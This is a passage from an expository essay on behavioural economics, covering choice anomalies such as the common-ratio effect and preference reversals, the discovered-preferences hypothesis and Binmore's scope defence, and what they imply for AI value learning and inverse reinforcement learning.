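# Inferring true preferences from inconsistent choices: the discovered-preferences hypothesis and its limits for value learning

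## What makes choices inconsistent, and why is that a problem for inferring preferences?

Economists usually learn what people want by watching what they choose. Someone who takes tea when coffee is also available presumably prefers tea, and with enough such choices an observer can rank all the options. This method works only if the choices are consistent, and since the 1950s experimenters have found many cases in which they aren't. For example, a person may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. Economists call such a pattern an anomaly if it is systematic, recurs when others repeat the experiment, and contradicts a standard theory of rational choice.

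An anomaly leaves it unclear what the person's true preference is, meaning what they want apart from any errors in choosing, and may even leave it unclear whether they have one. Economists and psychologists have argued about this for decades. Computer scientists now face the same question because some of them want AI systems to infer what people want from their behaviour.

### Preference, utility and revealed preference

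A preference ordering is a ranking that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. Transitivity means that someone who ranks q at least as high as r, and r at least as high as s, also ranks q at least as high as s. Utility represents the ranking by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. These numbers need not measure pleasure or anything else in the person's head.

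Gambles need more structure. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, sets out the usual route, which adds two axioms to the ordering. Continuity requires that if r lies between q and s in the ranking, some mixture of q and s is exactly as good as r. Independence requires that if a person prefers q to r, they still prefer q after someone mixes both with the same third gamble in the same proportions. (If you would rather win a week in Rome than a week in Oslo, you should rather have a 10% chance of Rome than a 10% chance of Oslo.) Anyone who satisfies all of these axioms ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

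V(q) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here u(x) is the utility of outcome x and p is its probability. Under this formula, a person can be cautious and still choose consistently. If each extra dollar adds less to their utility than the one before, they will turn down every fair bet.

The principle of revealed preference connects preferences to choice data. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) distinguish mental preferences, which are a person's actual attitudes to the options, from behavioural preferences, which are a ranking that would reproduce the person's choices if they always picked the highest-ranked option available. A behavioural ranking exists exactly when the choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, a diner who picks salmon from a menu of salmon, steak and pasta must also pick salmon when the pasta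 runs out. The standard economic approach then assumes that the behavioural ranking is the same as the mental one, which choices alone can't confirm.

### The common-ratio effect

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known version of this anomaly in 1979, building on an example the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. They asked people to choose between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and also between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second problem is the first with both probabilities divided by four, hence the name "common ratio". In the first problem, 80% took the sure 3,000. In the second, 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. The raw data are lost, but these percentages imply that at least 45% of participants chose both the sure 3,000 and the 20% chance of 4,000.

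No utility function allows both. Set u(0) = 0, which is harmless because adding a constant to every utility changes no ranking. Then:

Taking the sure 3,000 means u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

Taking the 20% chance means 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and multiplying by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000).

The two lines contradict each other for any values of u(3,000) and u(4,000), so supposing that the person is unusually timid or fond of money doesn't resolve the contradiction.

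Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 143 experimental designs from 39 articles. They found the effect in 59.4% of the designs, no effect in 30.1% and the reverse effect in 10.5%. The common-ratio effect appeared more often when the experimenter scaled the probabilities down by a large factor, when the middle prize was close to the top prize, and when the stakes were large but imaginary.

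People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and this noise alone can produce what looks like a common-ratio effect. Suppose everyone maximizes expected utility and slightly prefers the sure thing, but random error means they choose it only 80% of the time. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If the error stays the same size and follows the common logistic curve, they now choose the safer gamble only about 59% of the time. People then choose the safe option first and the risky one second in about 33% of cases, and do the opposite in about 12%, although nobody has inconsistent preferences.

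McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, addressed this worry by asking 900 online participants for valuations instead of choices. Roughly, participants named the amount of money that would make them indifferent to each gamble, once with the original probabilities and once with the scaled-down ones. The researchers found no systematic common-ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, replied that the valuation tests have biases of their own, and that it is safer to use a simpler test, which checks whether the majority choice reverses. Under a wide range of noise models, error can shrink a majority towards one half but can't turn it into a minority. In the example above, error shrinks the majority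 from 80% to 59%, whereas in Kahneman and Tversky's data the share fell from 80% to 35%. By this stricter test, 41% of the same 143 designs show the effect and 7% show the reverse.

One can still defend expected utility by letting people differ in their preferences and letting each person's error rate in each problem be anything up to 50%, but the resulting test almost never rejects the theory. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 sets of choices from prospect theory, a rival theory in which people distort probabilities. The permissive test rejected expected utility in 3 of them, and the strict test rejected it in 9,727. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also concede that in the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, the strict test finds the effect and its reverse equally often, at 10% each, and part of the reason is that earlier experimenters had mostly studied gambles chosen to bring out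 the effect.

Researchers can assume less about noise if they use response times. People decide faster when one option is clearly better for them, so the speed of a choice helps indicate how strong the preference is. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues gave 115 students in Zurich 18 pairs of gambles, each pair eleven times, and timed every answer. They inferred that a student preferred x to y only if, for every time limit, the student had picked x within that limit in at least as many of the repetitions as y. When that condition holds, every model in a very broad class that fits the data gives x the higher utility. When it fails, the method infers no preference, so it can only undercount anomalies. They could infer a preference in almost 90% of cases, and they still found common-ratio reversals.

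So the effect seems to be real for some people and some gambles, but it is less universal than textbooks suggest. Each of these teams had to assume something about how preferences turn into choices to establish even that much. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues map the patterns over a wider range of gambles and find that no prominent existing model explains them.

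### Preference reversal, and how to ask for a price

The common-ratio effect violates the independence axiom, but a theorist can drop that axiom and still assume that people have a stable ranking of gambles. Starmer counts more than ten theories that do this or something close to it. He notes that other violations seem to challenge the assumption that choices come from well-defined preferences at all, and preference reversal is the obvious candidate.

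The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people's choices between bets tracked the probabilities, while the prices they put on bets tracked the amount to win. They reasoned that they could therefore design pairs of bets for which people's choices and prices would disagree. One pair in Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had a safe bet with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between bets like these, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the students, 127 reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safe bet, by asking more for the long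 shot.

Those bets were imaginary, and an economist will object that participants had no reason to think hard about their prices. Sensible sellers also ordinarily ask for more than the least they would accept. The standard remedy is the BDM procedure from Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), *Measuring utility by a single-response sequential method*. The participant owns a bet and states a minimum selling price. The experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the participant sells and receives the offer, which may be well above what they asked. Otherwise they keep the bet and play it.

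The seller's best strategy is to state exactly what the bet is worth to them. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, gives the example of someone who values a bet at £3. If they say £4 and the offer turns out to be £3.50, they keep a bet worth £3 when they could have had £3.50. If they say £2 and the offer is £2.50, they sell a £3 bet for £2.50. Saying £3 avoids both mistakes whatever the offer. The stated price affects whether the bet is sold but not how much the seller gets for it, so there's nothing to gain by bargaining.

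Braga points out in a footnote that the argument relies on the independence axiom, because a participant who states a price is choosing a compound gamble over all the possible offers. Stating the true value may not be best for people who violate independence, as the common-ratio effect suggests many do. Participants may also not follow the reasoning. The economists Timothy Cason and Charles Plott gave people a card that the experimenter would redeem for $2, so that its value was not in doubt, and asked for a selling price under BDM. According to *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*, 83% named a price more than five cents away from $2.

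Lichtenstein and Slovic used BDM in their third experiment, with a roulette wheel supplying the offers. The 14 students received lengthy individual coaching and real payouts, but reversals still occurred. The table shows each type of reversal as a share of all pairs of answers in each experiment.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
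| --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Real bets, selling prices under BDM | 32.1% | 4.8% |

The reversals are an anomaly because they are lopsided, whereas carelessness should produce reversals in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked this with a model in which each person has one true ranking and misreports it at some fixed rate in each task. Solving for the model's probabilities gave imaginary numbers, and the nearest admissible case required the two columns to be equal. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. In the first experiment they rated the strength of their preferences at nearly 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the ratings were just as high for the choices they later reversed.

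Economists were suspicious of the finding, and in 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott ran their own version of the experiment with the stated aim of discrediting it as applied to economics. According to Braga, when participants received a flat fee, 56% of their choices of the safe bet were inconsistent with the prices they later gave, compared with 70% when they played for real money.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the inconsistency more to how people calculate prices than to what they want. A person who has to name a price for a bet starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts downwards for the odds, usually by too little. The safe bet needs hardly any adjustment, but the long shot needs a large one, so people tend to price it too high. They have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

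### Buying prices and selling prices

The table may show another anomaly. People tend to demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, a gap that economists call the endowment effect. Theory allows some difference, because a buyer who plays a bet is poorer by its price and a seller who keeps it is not, but for small sums the difference should be slight. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' average payoff, while in the second, buying prices were slightly below the average payoff. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments used different students and different bets. But if the gap is real, an observer who wants to know what a bet is worth to someone has two answers and no obvious reason to pick either.

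### What the observer doesn't see

A choice depends on what the person wants, what they believe the options are, and how they use both to decide. The observer sees only the choice. Rubinstein and Salant give two examples of how an observer can infer the wrong preferences. In one, a manager receives two candidates' files in an alphabetical pile and picks candidate A without reading them, because the manager likes whatever is on top. The observer wrongly concludes that the manager thinks A is the better candidate. In the other, a person has a clear notion of what would make them happy but reliably does the opposite because of a fault in their "operating system". This person's choices are perfectly consistent and pass every test of revealed preference, but the ranking an observer infers from them is the reverse of the person's true ranking.

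The second example shows that even if people chose consistently, that wouldn't be enough to infer their preferences. Anomalies at least show the observer that the assumed link between wanting and choosing has failed somewhere.

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from their behaviour or feedback, instead of programming it in. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of value-learning techniques in which an algorithm looks for a reward function that would account for the behaviour it observes. A reward function gives outcomes or actions a numerical score. Value learning and IRL both face the economist's problem because they need a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how a person's preferences produce their choices, and the data don't include one.

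A student chose the safe bet and then asked a higher price for the long shot. This behavior can be interpreted in three ways, and each requires the observer to do something different.

Perhaps the student does prefer one of the bets but has not yet found out which. The discovered-preferences hypothesis, developed by Plott and Vernon Smith, holds that practice, feedback and incentives bring coherent preferences to light. After the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the students who had reversed and pressed them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only when the experimenter showed them a money pump. The experimenter would sell the student the long shot at the student's high price, swap it for the safe bet the student preferred, buy that back at the student's lower price, and repeat. If the hypothesis is right, the observer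 should wait and give more weight to the choices people make after they have learned.

Another possibility is that the student had a definite preference all along, and the observer has the wrong behavioural model. If the student sets a price by starting from $16 and adjusting down too little, the price will be higher than what the long shot is worth to them. The observer then has to find out how people actually produce prices and choices, and correct for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic warned that attempts to infer utilities from bids or choices "should be regarded with suspicion", because the inferences are likely to change with the way the question is put.

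The remaining possibility is that people had no preference between the bets until somebody asked. Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it on the spot from cues in the question and the setting. Two of the eleven students refused to change anything and insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. Another explained that the long shot's worth had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". If the students constructed their preferences this way, there was no earlier preference for an observer to recover.

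The readings can each be right about different people or different anomalies, and we can't tell from choices alone which reading applies in which case. A system that learned only from this student's choices would give the student the safe bet, while one that learned only from the student's prices would give the long shot. If the student keeps answering the same way, more data of either kind will make each system more confident.

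## What do Smith and Plott mean by discovered preferences?

In 1979, Charles Plott and David Grether tried to eliminate preference reversals by paying participants real money, but the reversals persisted and, on one measure, became more common. Yet Plott and Vernon Smith were also running laboratory markets in which standard economic theory predicted prices well. The discovered-preferences hypothesis could explain both results. On this view, people may start out confused about what they want or how to get it, and markets give them the chance to find out.

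### Markets without theorists

Smith had been running such markets since the 1950s. In a typical one, the experimenter gives each buyer a card showing what the experimenter will pay them for a unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card showing what a unit will cost them. Nobody sees anyone else's card. The traders call out bids and offers until they run out of deals worth making, and then the experimenter starts another round with the same cards.

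Suppose four buyers' cards show $3.00, $2.50, $2.10 and $1.50, and four sellers' cards show $1.00, $1.50, $1.90 and $2.50. At any price between $1.90 and $2.10, exactly three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell, so the theory predicts three trades in that range. No trader could work this out, because it depends on cards they haven't seen. Prices in such markets still tend to settle close to the predicted level within a few rounds.

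*Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* (Plott, 1986) defends the theory of rational choice with results like these and describes four uses for the theory. Experimenters need it to give participants preferences, since the cards only work if people prefer more money to less. It appears in models that successfully predict complicated behaviour such as speculation and bidding. It helps explain results that would otherwise make no sense, and it has helped people design new institutions. Plott concedes that experimenters can reject the theory in direct tests, but he says economists keep it because "neither an alternative theory nor an alternative general principle accomplishes so much".

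This is a practical defence, and it doesn't require any particular person to have coherent preferences. Smith made a similar argument in papers from 1989 onwards. Traders don't have to reason like theorists to end up where the theory predicts, because the rules of the market and the results of earlier trades can guide them there. So if people reason badly on a psychologist's questionnaire, that is only weak evidence against the theory.

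But the experimenter uses the cards to set what a unit is worth to each buyer, so these markets show that people learn to act well on a preference someone else has given them. They don't show that people have a coherent preference of their own about, say, a 33% chance of winning $16.

### Reward and the effort of deciding

Smith also thought people make mistakes because deciding well takes effort. He and the economist James Walker argued in 1993 that people put in more effort when more money depends on the decision.

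A small model shows how this works. Suppose there is a best bid for some participant, and their actual bid equals the best one plus a random error. An error of size e costs them r × e², where r is the scale of the rewards. Each unit of effort costs them c, and z units of effort reduce the variance of the error to s²/z. The participant then picks z to make the total cost as small as possible:

total cost = r × s²/z + c × z

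The minimum is at z = s√(r/c), and the variance of the remaining error is s√(c/r). If the experimenter multiplies the rewards by four, the variance halves, but no finite reward brings it to zero. The variance depends on the ratio of c to r, so making the task easier can reduce it as much as raising the reward. Because the error is squared, small errors also lose participants very little money. A bid that is ten cents off loses a twenty-fifth as much as one that is fifty cents off. Participants in many experiments may therefore have had little reason to do better.

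In this model, errors fall evenly on both sides of the right answer, and higher rewards narrow the spread. Preference reversals mostly go in one direction, so the model can explain them only if extra effort also removes a bias. Someone who prices a bet by starting from the amount to win would have to abandon that habit, or at least adjust further from that amount, when the stakes go up. Grether and Plott's participants didn't do this. A defender of the theory therefore needs something other than money to change how people choose, and Plott later argued that practice does.

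### Plott's three stages

Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, observes that economists study individuals to understand groups, such as markets and committees, and seldom ask what goes on inside anyone's head. He then describes three stages through which individuals come to behave as economic theory requires: untutored choice, practised choice, and choice that anticipates the rationality of other people.

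A club might sell a case of wine every month by sealed bids, with the highest bidder getting the wine and paying what they bid. A newcomer bids an amount that seems about right, perhaps because it is close to a number they saw on the label. They are trying to do well for themselves, but they respond to whatever they happen to notice.

After a year of bidding, they have drunk several of the wines and seen many of the winning bids. They know roughly what a case is worth to them, and they have learned that they gain nothing by winning if they bid that much. Their bids have become steadier, and an economist could now describe them fairly well with a stable preference.

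Finally, they start to think about how the other members bid. Suppose there is one rival, whose value for the wine is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, and who always bids half that value. For someone who values the wine at £60, a bid of b wins with probability 2b/100 and earns 60 − b, so the average gain is (60 − b) × 2b/100. This is largest at b = £30. So bidding half is the best response to a rival who bids half, and two bidders who both understand this have no reason to change. But the calculation no longer holds if the rival is a newcomer who bids at random, so anticipating other people's rationality only helps once they have had some practice too.

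The step from untutored to practised choice matters most for inferring preferences, because it is supposed to make a person's wants visible. Strategic choice can hide them again. An observer can infer a value of £60 from the £30 bid only if they know that the bidder bids half of what the item is worth to them.

Plott uses the word "discovered" quite broadly. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, quotes him as including expectations, beliefs and attitudes to risk among the things people discover, and as writing that people come to understand what they want through "reflection and practice". Plott gives psychology a limited role. According to Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, he held that if psychological principles help explain social choices at all, they must explain "deviations from the general tendencies explained by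 the rational choice models".

### Four claims that can come apart

The hypothesis combines four claims:

1. The person already has a coherent preference.
2. Given practice, feedback and incentives, their choices settle on it.
3. They would have ended up in the same place whatever route they took, including whatever prices they saw along the way.
4. Ordinary life supplies enough practice of the right kind.

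Evidence for one of these is easy to mistake for evidence of the others. The most tempting mistake is to see choices stabilize and conclude that an underlying preference already existed.

Tufano gives a simple model in which choices settle with no such preference behind them. People start with only a vague idea of what something is worth, and after each round they move part of the way towards the last market price:

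new bid = old bid + θ × (last price − old bid)

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is one half, and a person at first asks £1.00 to do an unpleasant task. In a market where the price stays at 40p, they ask 70p in the next round, then 55p, and so on towards 40p. In a market where the price stays at £2.00, the same person asks £1.50, then £1.75, and so on towards £2.00. They become more consistent in both markets, and an observer of either might conclude that they had discovered what the task was worth to them. Economists call this drift towards past prices a shaping effect.

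Tufano therefore compares several markets. If the experimenter assigns people to markets at random, the average bid should start about the same in each. The discovered-preferences hypothesis implies that the averages should stay equal in later rounds, even if everyone begins by asking too much, since people in every market would be correcting the same error. Shaping allows the averages to drift apart while the bids within each market bunch together, so bunching alone is weak evidence for discovery. The test also requires that traders have no good reason to follow the price. Someone who plans to resell the good, or who thinks other people's tastes are a guide to their own, can sensibly change their bid after seeing what others will pay.

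Whether people discover their preferences in ordinary life is a separate question from whether they do so in laboratory markets. In *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis*, van de Kuilen (2009) lists what people need to learn: similar decisions that keep coming up, feedback on the consequences, and ample incentives to reflect. Someone who buys coffee every day has all of this, but few people buy more than a handful of houses. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, expect learning to be particularly hard for houses, jobs and life partners, because even one trial is a large commitment. They also mention charitable donations and valuing the environment, where people may not be able to tell what they got for their money even afterwards. Sugden notes that many economists defended expected utility by claiming that people do get the chance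 to learn in the decisions most relevant to economics. Ken Binmore, whose own version sets conditions on when the theory should apply, was one of them. That claim could be true of grocery shopping but false of choosing a pension.

### Learning the rules and learning the taste

The wine bidder learned two things in their first year: what the wine was worth to them and how to bid for it. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, call these value learning and institutional learning. Economists don't always say which one they mean. For example, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, describe the hypothesis as the claim that people have coherent underlying preferences and need opportunities and incentives to find out which actions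 best satisfy them. This description covers learning how to bid, while Plott's also covers learning what one wants.

The two kinds of learning call for different corrections. Suppose one bidder knows that the wine is worth £60 to them and mistakenly bids £60. An observer who understands the mistake can recover the bidder's preference from the bid. Another bidder has never tasted the wine, guesses that it is worth £60, and would find on drinking it that it is worth £20. This bidder may be handling the auction well, but their bid is based on a forecast, and an observer can't recover the £20 from it by studying how people bid.

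They also predict different effects of practice. If people are learning how an auction works, their improvement should carry over to other goods sold the same way, whereas if they are learning about the wine, it should carry over to other ways of buying the same wine. An experiment that repeats one task with one good can't distinguish these two kinds of learning.

Institutional learning seems to better describe the people who gave the wrong selling price for a card worth exactly $2, since they had nothing to discover about their tastes. Gambles are harder to classify. The odds and prizes are written down, so a person could only discover by playing how it feels to take the risk, and perhaps how they feel about losing. Plott counts attitudes to risk among the things people discover, but a few plays may not teach anyone much. Lichtenstein and Slovic's long shot had a 67% chance of losing, so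 about 30% of people who played it three times would never see it win.

### What discovery would look like in a record of choices

If people learn their tastes by trying things, the order of their choices should matter, though it doesn't in standard revealed-preference theory. In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel (2024) take the order into account and illustrate this with travellers who are new to Indian food. The table shows two of their examples.

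| Round | Traveller A | Traveller B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Picks paneer from dahl, paneer and dosa | Picks paneer from paneer and dosa |
| 2 | Picks dahl from dahl and paneer | Picks dahl from dahl and dosa |
| 3 | Picks paneer from paneer and dosa | Picks paneer from dahl, paneer and dosa |
| 4 | Picks dahl from dahl and dosa | Picks dahl from dahl and paneer |

The travellers make the same choices from the same four menus, only in a different order. Both contradict themselves by picking paneer when dahl is available and dahl when paneer is available.

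In Ferreira and Gravel's least demanding model, a person is discovering a preference if there is one fixed ranking such that they always pick either something they have never tried or the highest-ranked of the things they have tried. Traveller A meets this condition because A's choice of dahl in round 2 is A's first, so it may be an experiment. Traveller B does not, because B has tried both dishes by round 3 and picks paneer over dahl in that round, then dahl over paneer in round 4.

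But A's record doesn't give the hypothesis much support. After round 2, A never sees dahl and paneer on the same menu again, so we can't tell whether A has learned to prefer either one. The evidence would be stronger if several later menus offered both and A kept picking the same dish.

The other models in the paper also restrict how people choose between things they haven't tried. In one, people start with a guess about how they will rank the dishes, and they only move a dish in the ranking after tasting it. So they can't pick familiar paneer over untried dahl, then untried dahl over untried dosa, and then untried dosa over the paneer. In the forward-looking versions, the menus people expect to see later also matter. If people expect a dish to be on offer again, they might try it now to learn how much they like it, or avoid it because it's addictive.

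All these tests assume that one try is enough to learn. If it takes two tries to know a dish, Traveller B passes as well, since B had picked paneer only once before round 3 and dahl only once before round 4. Ferreira and Gravel acknowledge that any sequence of choices will fit if the observer allows enough tries. The hypothesis can fail a test only if someone fixes a fairly small number of tries beforehand.

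### Stable choices that are still wrong

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig argue that a person's choices may not reveal their true preferences even after those choices settle down. This can happen even when true preferences exist and people learn perfectly from experience. Trying something new usually means giving up something you already know you like, so a sensible person stops exploring at some point.

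They tested this with 646 people in an online game. Players spent a small budget each round on bread and on whichever of ten fictional fruits were available. Bread was always worth 65 points. Each fruit had a true value between 50 and 80 points, but players saw only a starting guess, which could be off by up to 25 points either way in some versions of the game and 49 in others. Once players bought one unit of a fruit, they saw its true value from then on.

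A player who looks only at the current round and first guesses that a fruit worth 75 points is worth 55 will buy bread instead, and will never find out that they are losing ten points a unit. If the player guesses 75 and the fruit is worth 55, they will buy it, learn its value and go back to bread. Experience therefore corrects optimistic mistakes more often than pessimistic ones.

The results fit this pattern. After the first five rounds, players reversed earlier choices less and less often. Among those who played 20 rounds, about three quarters bought nothing new in the last five rounds, but only 50% had tried everything, and only 58% had tried every fruit that was better than bread. On average, they underrated the fruits they had never tried by about 15 points. Depending on how adventurous one assumes they were, between 12% and 33% of these players had tried everything they had reason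 to try but had still missed a fruit better than bread. The losses were modest. Players earned about 95% of the possible points in the final round, and ordinary errors caused some of the shortfall.

The experimenters chose the true values, so the game can't show that people have coherent preferences outside it. But it does show that the second claim on the list can be false even if the first is true. An observer who inferred these players' preferences directly from their settled choices would conclude that many of them disliked fruits they had never tasted.

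The game also reveals a weakness in Ferreira and Gravel's tests. In 21% of all choices, players bought a good when they knew that another one on offer was worth more. Most of these errors were small, at under ten points. But under a test that allows no errors, many of these players would appear to have no stable ranking to discover, even though the experimenters had given them one. To avoid that mistake, the observer has to assume something about how often people make errors. The need for such an assumption also made the common-ratio effect so hard to establish.

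In an earlier theoretical paper, *Discovered Preferences for Risky and Non-Risky Goods*, Jacobson, Delaney and Moenig (2014) identify three kinds of options that people are most likely to rank wrongly after a limited time: those with random outcomes, those that looked unattractive at the start, and those that seldom come up. Gambles have random outcomes by definition, so the anomalies that started this debate involve options that people learn about slowly through experience.

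*Rationality as a Process* applies similar reasoning to consistency. Finding and resolving one's inconsistencies takes effort, and the benefit probably falls as the comparisons become more obscure, so a person may have good reason to leave some inconsistencies unresolved. Smith and Walker's argument supports the same conclusion. If people make errors because thinking takes effort, they will also leave some errors uncorrected.

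### The concession in "Prospect Theory"

Kahneman and Tversky had said something close to Plott's hypothesis in 1979, in the paper that presented the common-ratio results and introduced prospect theory. They wrote that departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", such as intransitive preferences. They added that people normally correct these anomalies once they notice them, and that the anomalies appear because people often have no opportunity to notice them.

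Sugden, who quotes the passage in full, finds it out of keeping with the rest of the paper. In it, Kahneman and Tversky assume that the axioms are the right standard. They also make the factual claims, without evidence for either, that people want to obey the axioms and that people fix violations when they discover them. Sugden first suspected that a referee had insisted on the paragraph, and later wondered if Kahneman and Tversky had included it as a tactic, so that they could attack expected utility as a description of behaviour without also having to attack it as an ideal.

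The relevant evidence at the time was mixed. When Lichtenstein and Slovic confronted students with their reversals, most changed an answer, but it is hard to tell whether the students had discovered a preference or given in to an experimenter who kept pressing them.

Plott goes further than Kahneman and Tversky's concession. They wrote that in many situations people don't get the chance to correct themselves, and expected prospect theory to describe those situations. The economists who took up the argument said that people usually do get that chance in the situations economists care about.

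### Kahneman's objection

Kahneman criticised this way of thinking in a 1996 comment on Plott's paper, and Sugden quotes the comment at length. Kahneman said that Plott keeps the rational model wherever it works and brings in special mechanisms wherever it doesn't, a division of labour he called "deeply problematic". In Kahneman's view, Plott never gives up the assumption of rationality, because he treats it as "latent" whenever behaviour fails to show it.

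Kahneman criticized Plott's method by comparing it to the study of vision. People mostly see accurately but are subject to illusions. A psychologist who followed Plott's method would treat accurate vision as normal and try to explain only the illusions. Kahneman thought this would be bad psychology, because accurate vision needs explaining too, and illusions help to explain it. For example, people overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur as a cue to distance. The same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day.

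The pricing in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment fits the comparison well. A student who starts from the amount to win prices the safe bet about right and the long shot much too high. The same mechanism produces both prices, so it would be odd to explain the good one by the student's preferences and the bad one by a psychological bias.

Plott has a reasonable answer, since his three stages explain rational choice as the result of practice, feedback and incentives. He could accept that the student prices bets by anchoring on the prize, and then ask whether they would still do so after losing money on twenty long shots. Kahneman's comparison even helps him in one respect. We can call a distance judgement in fog a mistake because there is a real distance that anyone can measure. If preferences are like distances, people have real preferences to discover.

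The difficulty is that nobody can measure preferences directly. In Smith's markets and in the fruit game, the experimenters know the right answer because they chose it. Elsewhere, observers have only people's choices, and under the hypothesis they should trust the later ones. If they decide that a person has practised enough because the choices now look coherent, they have assumed what they set out to show. Cubitt and colleagues remark that the hypothesis "appears to insulate" expected utility from experiments that contradict it, since a defender can always answer that the participants needed more practice.

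Plott can escape this charge if he says beforehand how much practice is enough, and counts it against his hypothesis if anomalies persist after that or if people in different markets settle on different preferences. He can leave the amount somewhat vague when predicting market prices, because a market can reach the predicted price while some of its traders are still confused. An observer who wants to know whether Traveller B prefers dahl or paneer can't leave it vague. If one taste is enough, B has contradicted themselves and the record supports no ranking, but if B needs two, B may still be finding out which they prefer.

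## Does Binmore's limit on the theory's scope answer the evidence?

Ken Binmore, a British economist and game theorist, agrees with Plott that economists shouldn't judge rational-choice theory by the choices of inexperienced people. He argues that the theory predicts well only under certain conditions, and that the experiments people cite against it usually don't meet them. This argument, the scope defence, doesn't claim that a coherent preference lies behind inexperienced people's choices. If Binmore is right, economists can keep the theory, but anyone who wants to infer preferences from behaviour will have to treat much of that behaviour as weak evidence.

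### Three conditions

In *Why Experiment in Economics?* (1999), Binmore limited the theory to settings where people have reason to think and a chance to learn from experience. He gives three conditions in *Why do people cooperate?* (2006):

1. The problem is not too complex, and the experimenter presents it clearly.
2. The participants have adequate incentives.
3. They have ample time to learn by trial and error.

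Binmore says that when an experiment meets these conditions, people usually end up close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. He says they also behave roughly as if they wanted only money.

Binmore counts Plott and Smith in his own camp, but he and Plott describe beginners differently. Plott would say that someone bidding for wine for the first time has a value for the wine and hasn't found it yet. Binmore says of beginners that it is "not useful to model them as maximizing anything at all". He rejects what he calls the Victorian view that people have utility functions in their heads. For him, a utility function describes consistent behaviour, so a beginner whose behaviour hasn't settled has no hidden utility for an observer to find.

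### What a beginner is doing

Binmore's favourite evidence comes from public-goods games. In a typical version, four players each receive 20 tokens. A player earns $1 for each token they keep, while each token they put into a common pot pays 40 cents to each of the four. If everyone contributes everything, they each earn $32, and if nobody contributes, they each earn $20. Yet every token a player contributes costs that player 60 cents, whatever the others do. If players care only about money, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing.

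Beginners contribute anyway, and Binmore's explanation is that the game reminds them of a situation they know, so they do what works there. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a public-goods game among the Orma, an East African people. Her research assistants recognised it at once as the "harambee" game, after the Swahili word for village collections to build things like schools. Villagers who don't pay into a real harambee face penalties. Ensminger's game had none, but the Orma still contributed generously, and she suggests the resemblance prompted them to.

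Ensminger interprets the Orma's contributions in the game mainly as evidence of which situation they thought they were in. An observer who saw only the game might instead conclude that they like giving money away.

This affects how much an observer can learn from a choice. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that a person prefers A or B. If practised people pick what they prefer 90% of the time, seeing one of them pick A raises the probability that they prefer A from 50% to 90%. If the wording of the question mostly decides what beginners pick, so that they pick what they prefer only 55% of the time, seeing a beginner pick A raises it only to 55%. Watching the beginner choose ten times under the same wording helps little, because the wording may be driving all ten choices. Even the 55% holds only if the beginner has a preference, which Binmore doesn't grant.

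### When mistakes cost almost nothing

Sugden lists Glenn Harrison with Binmore among the economists who defended expected utility in this way. Harrison made a separate case for the condition about incentives in 1994, arguing that subjects in many experiments lose very little by making choices that violate the theory.

The BDM procedure for selling a bet shows how small the penalty can be. Suppose a bet is worth v to its owner, who states a higher price s, and the random offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to M. The mistake matters only if the offer falls between v and s, which happens with probability (s − v)/M. When it does, the owner loses (s − v)/2 on average. So:

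expected loss = (s − v)² / 2M

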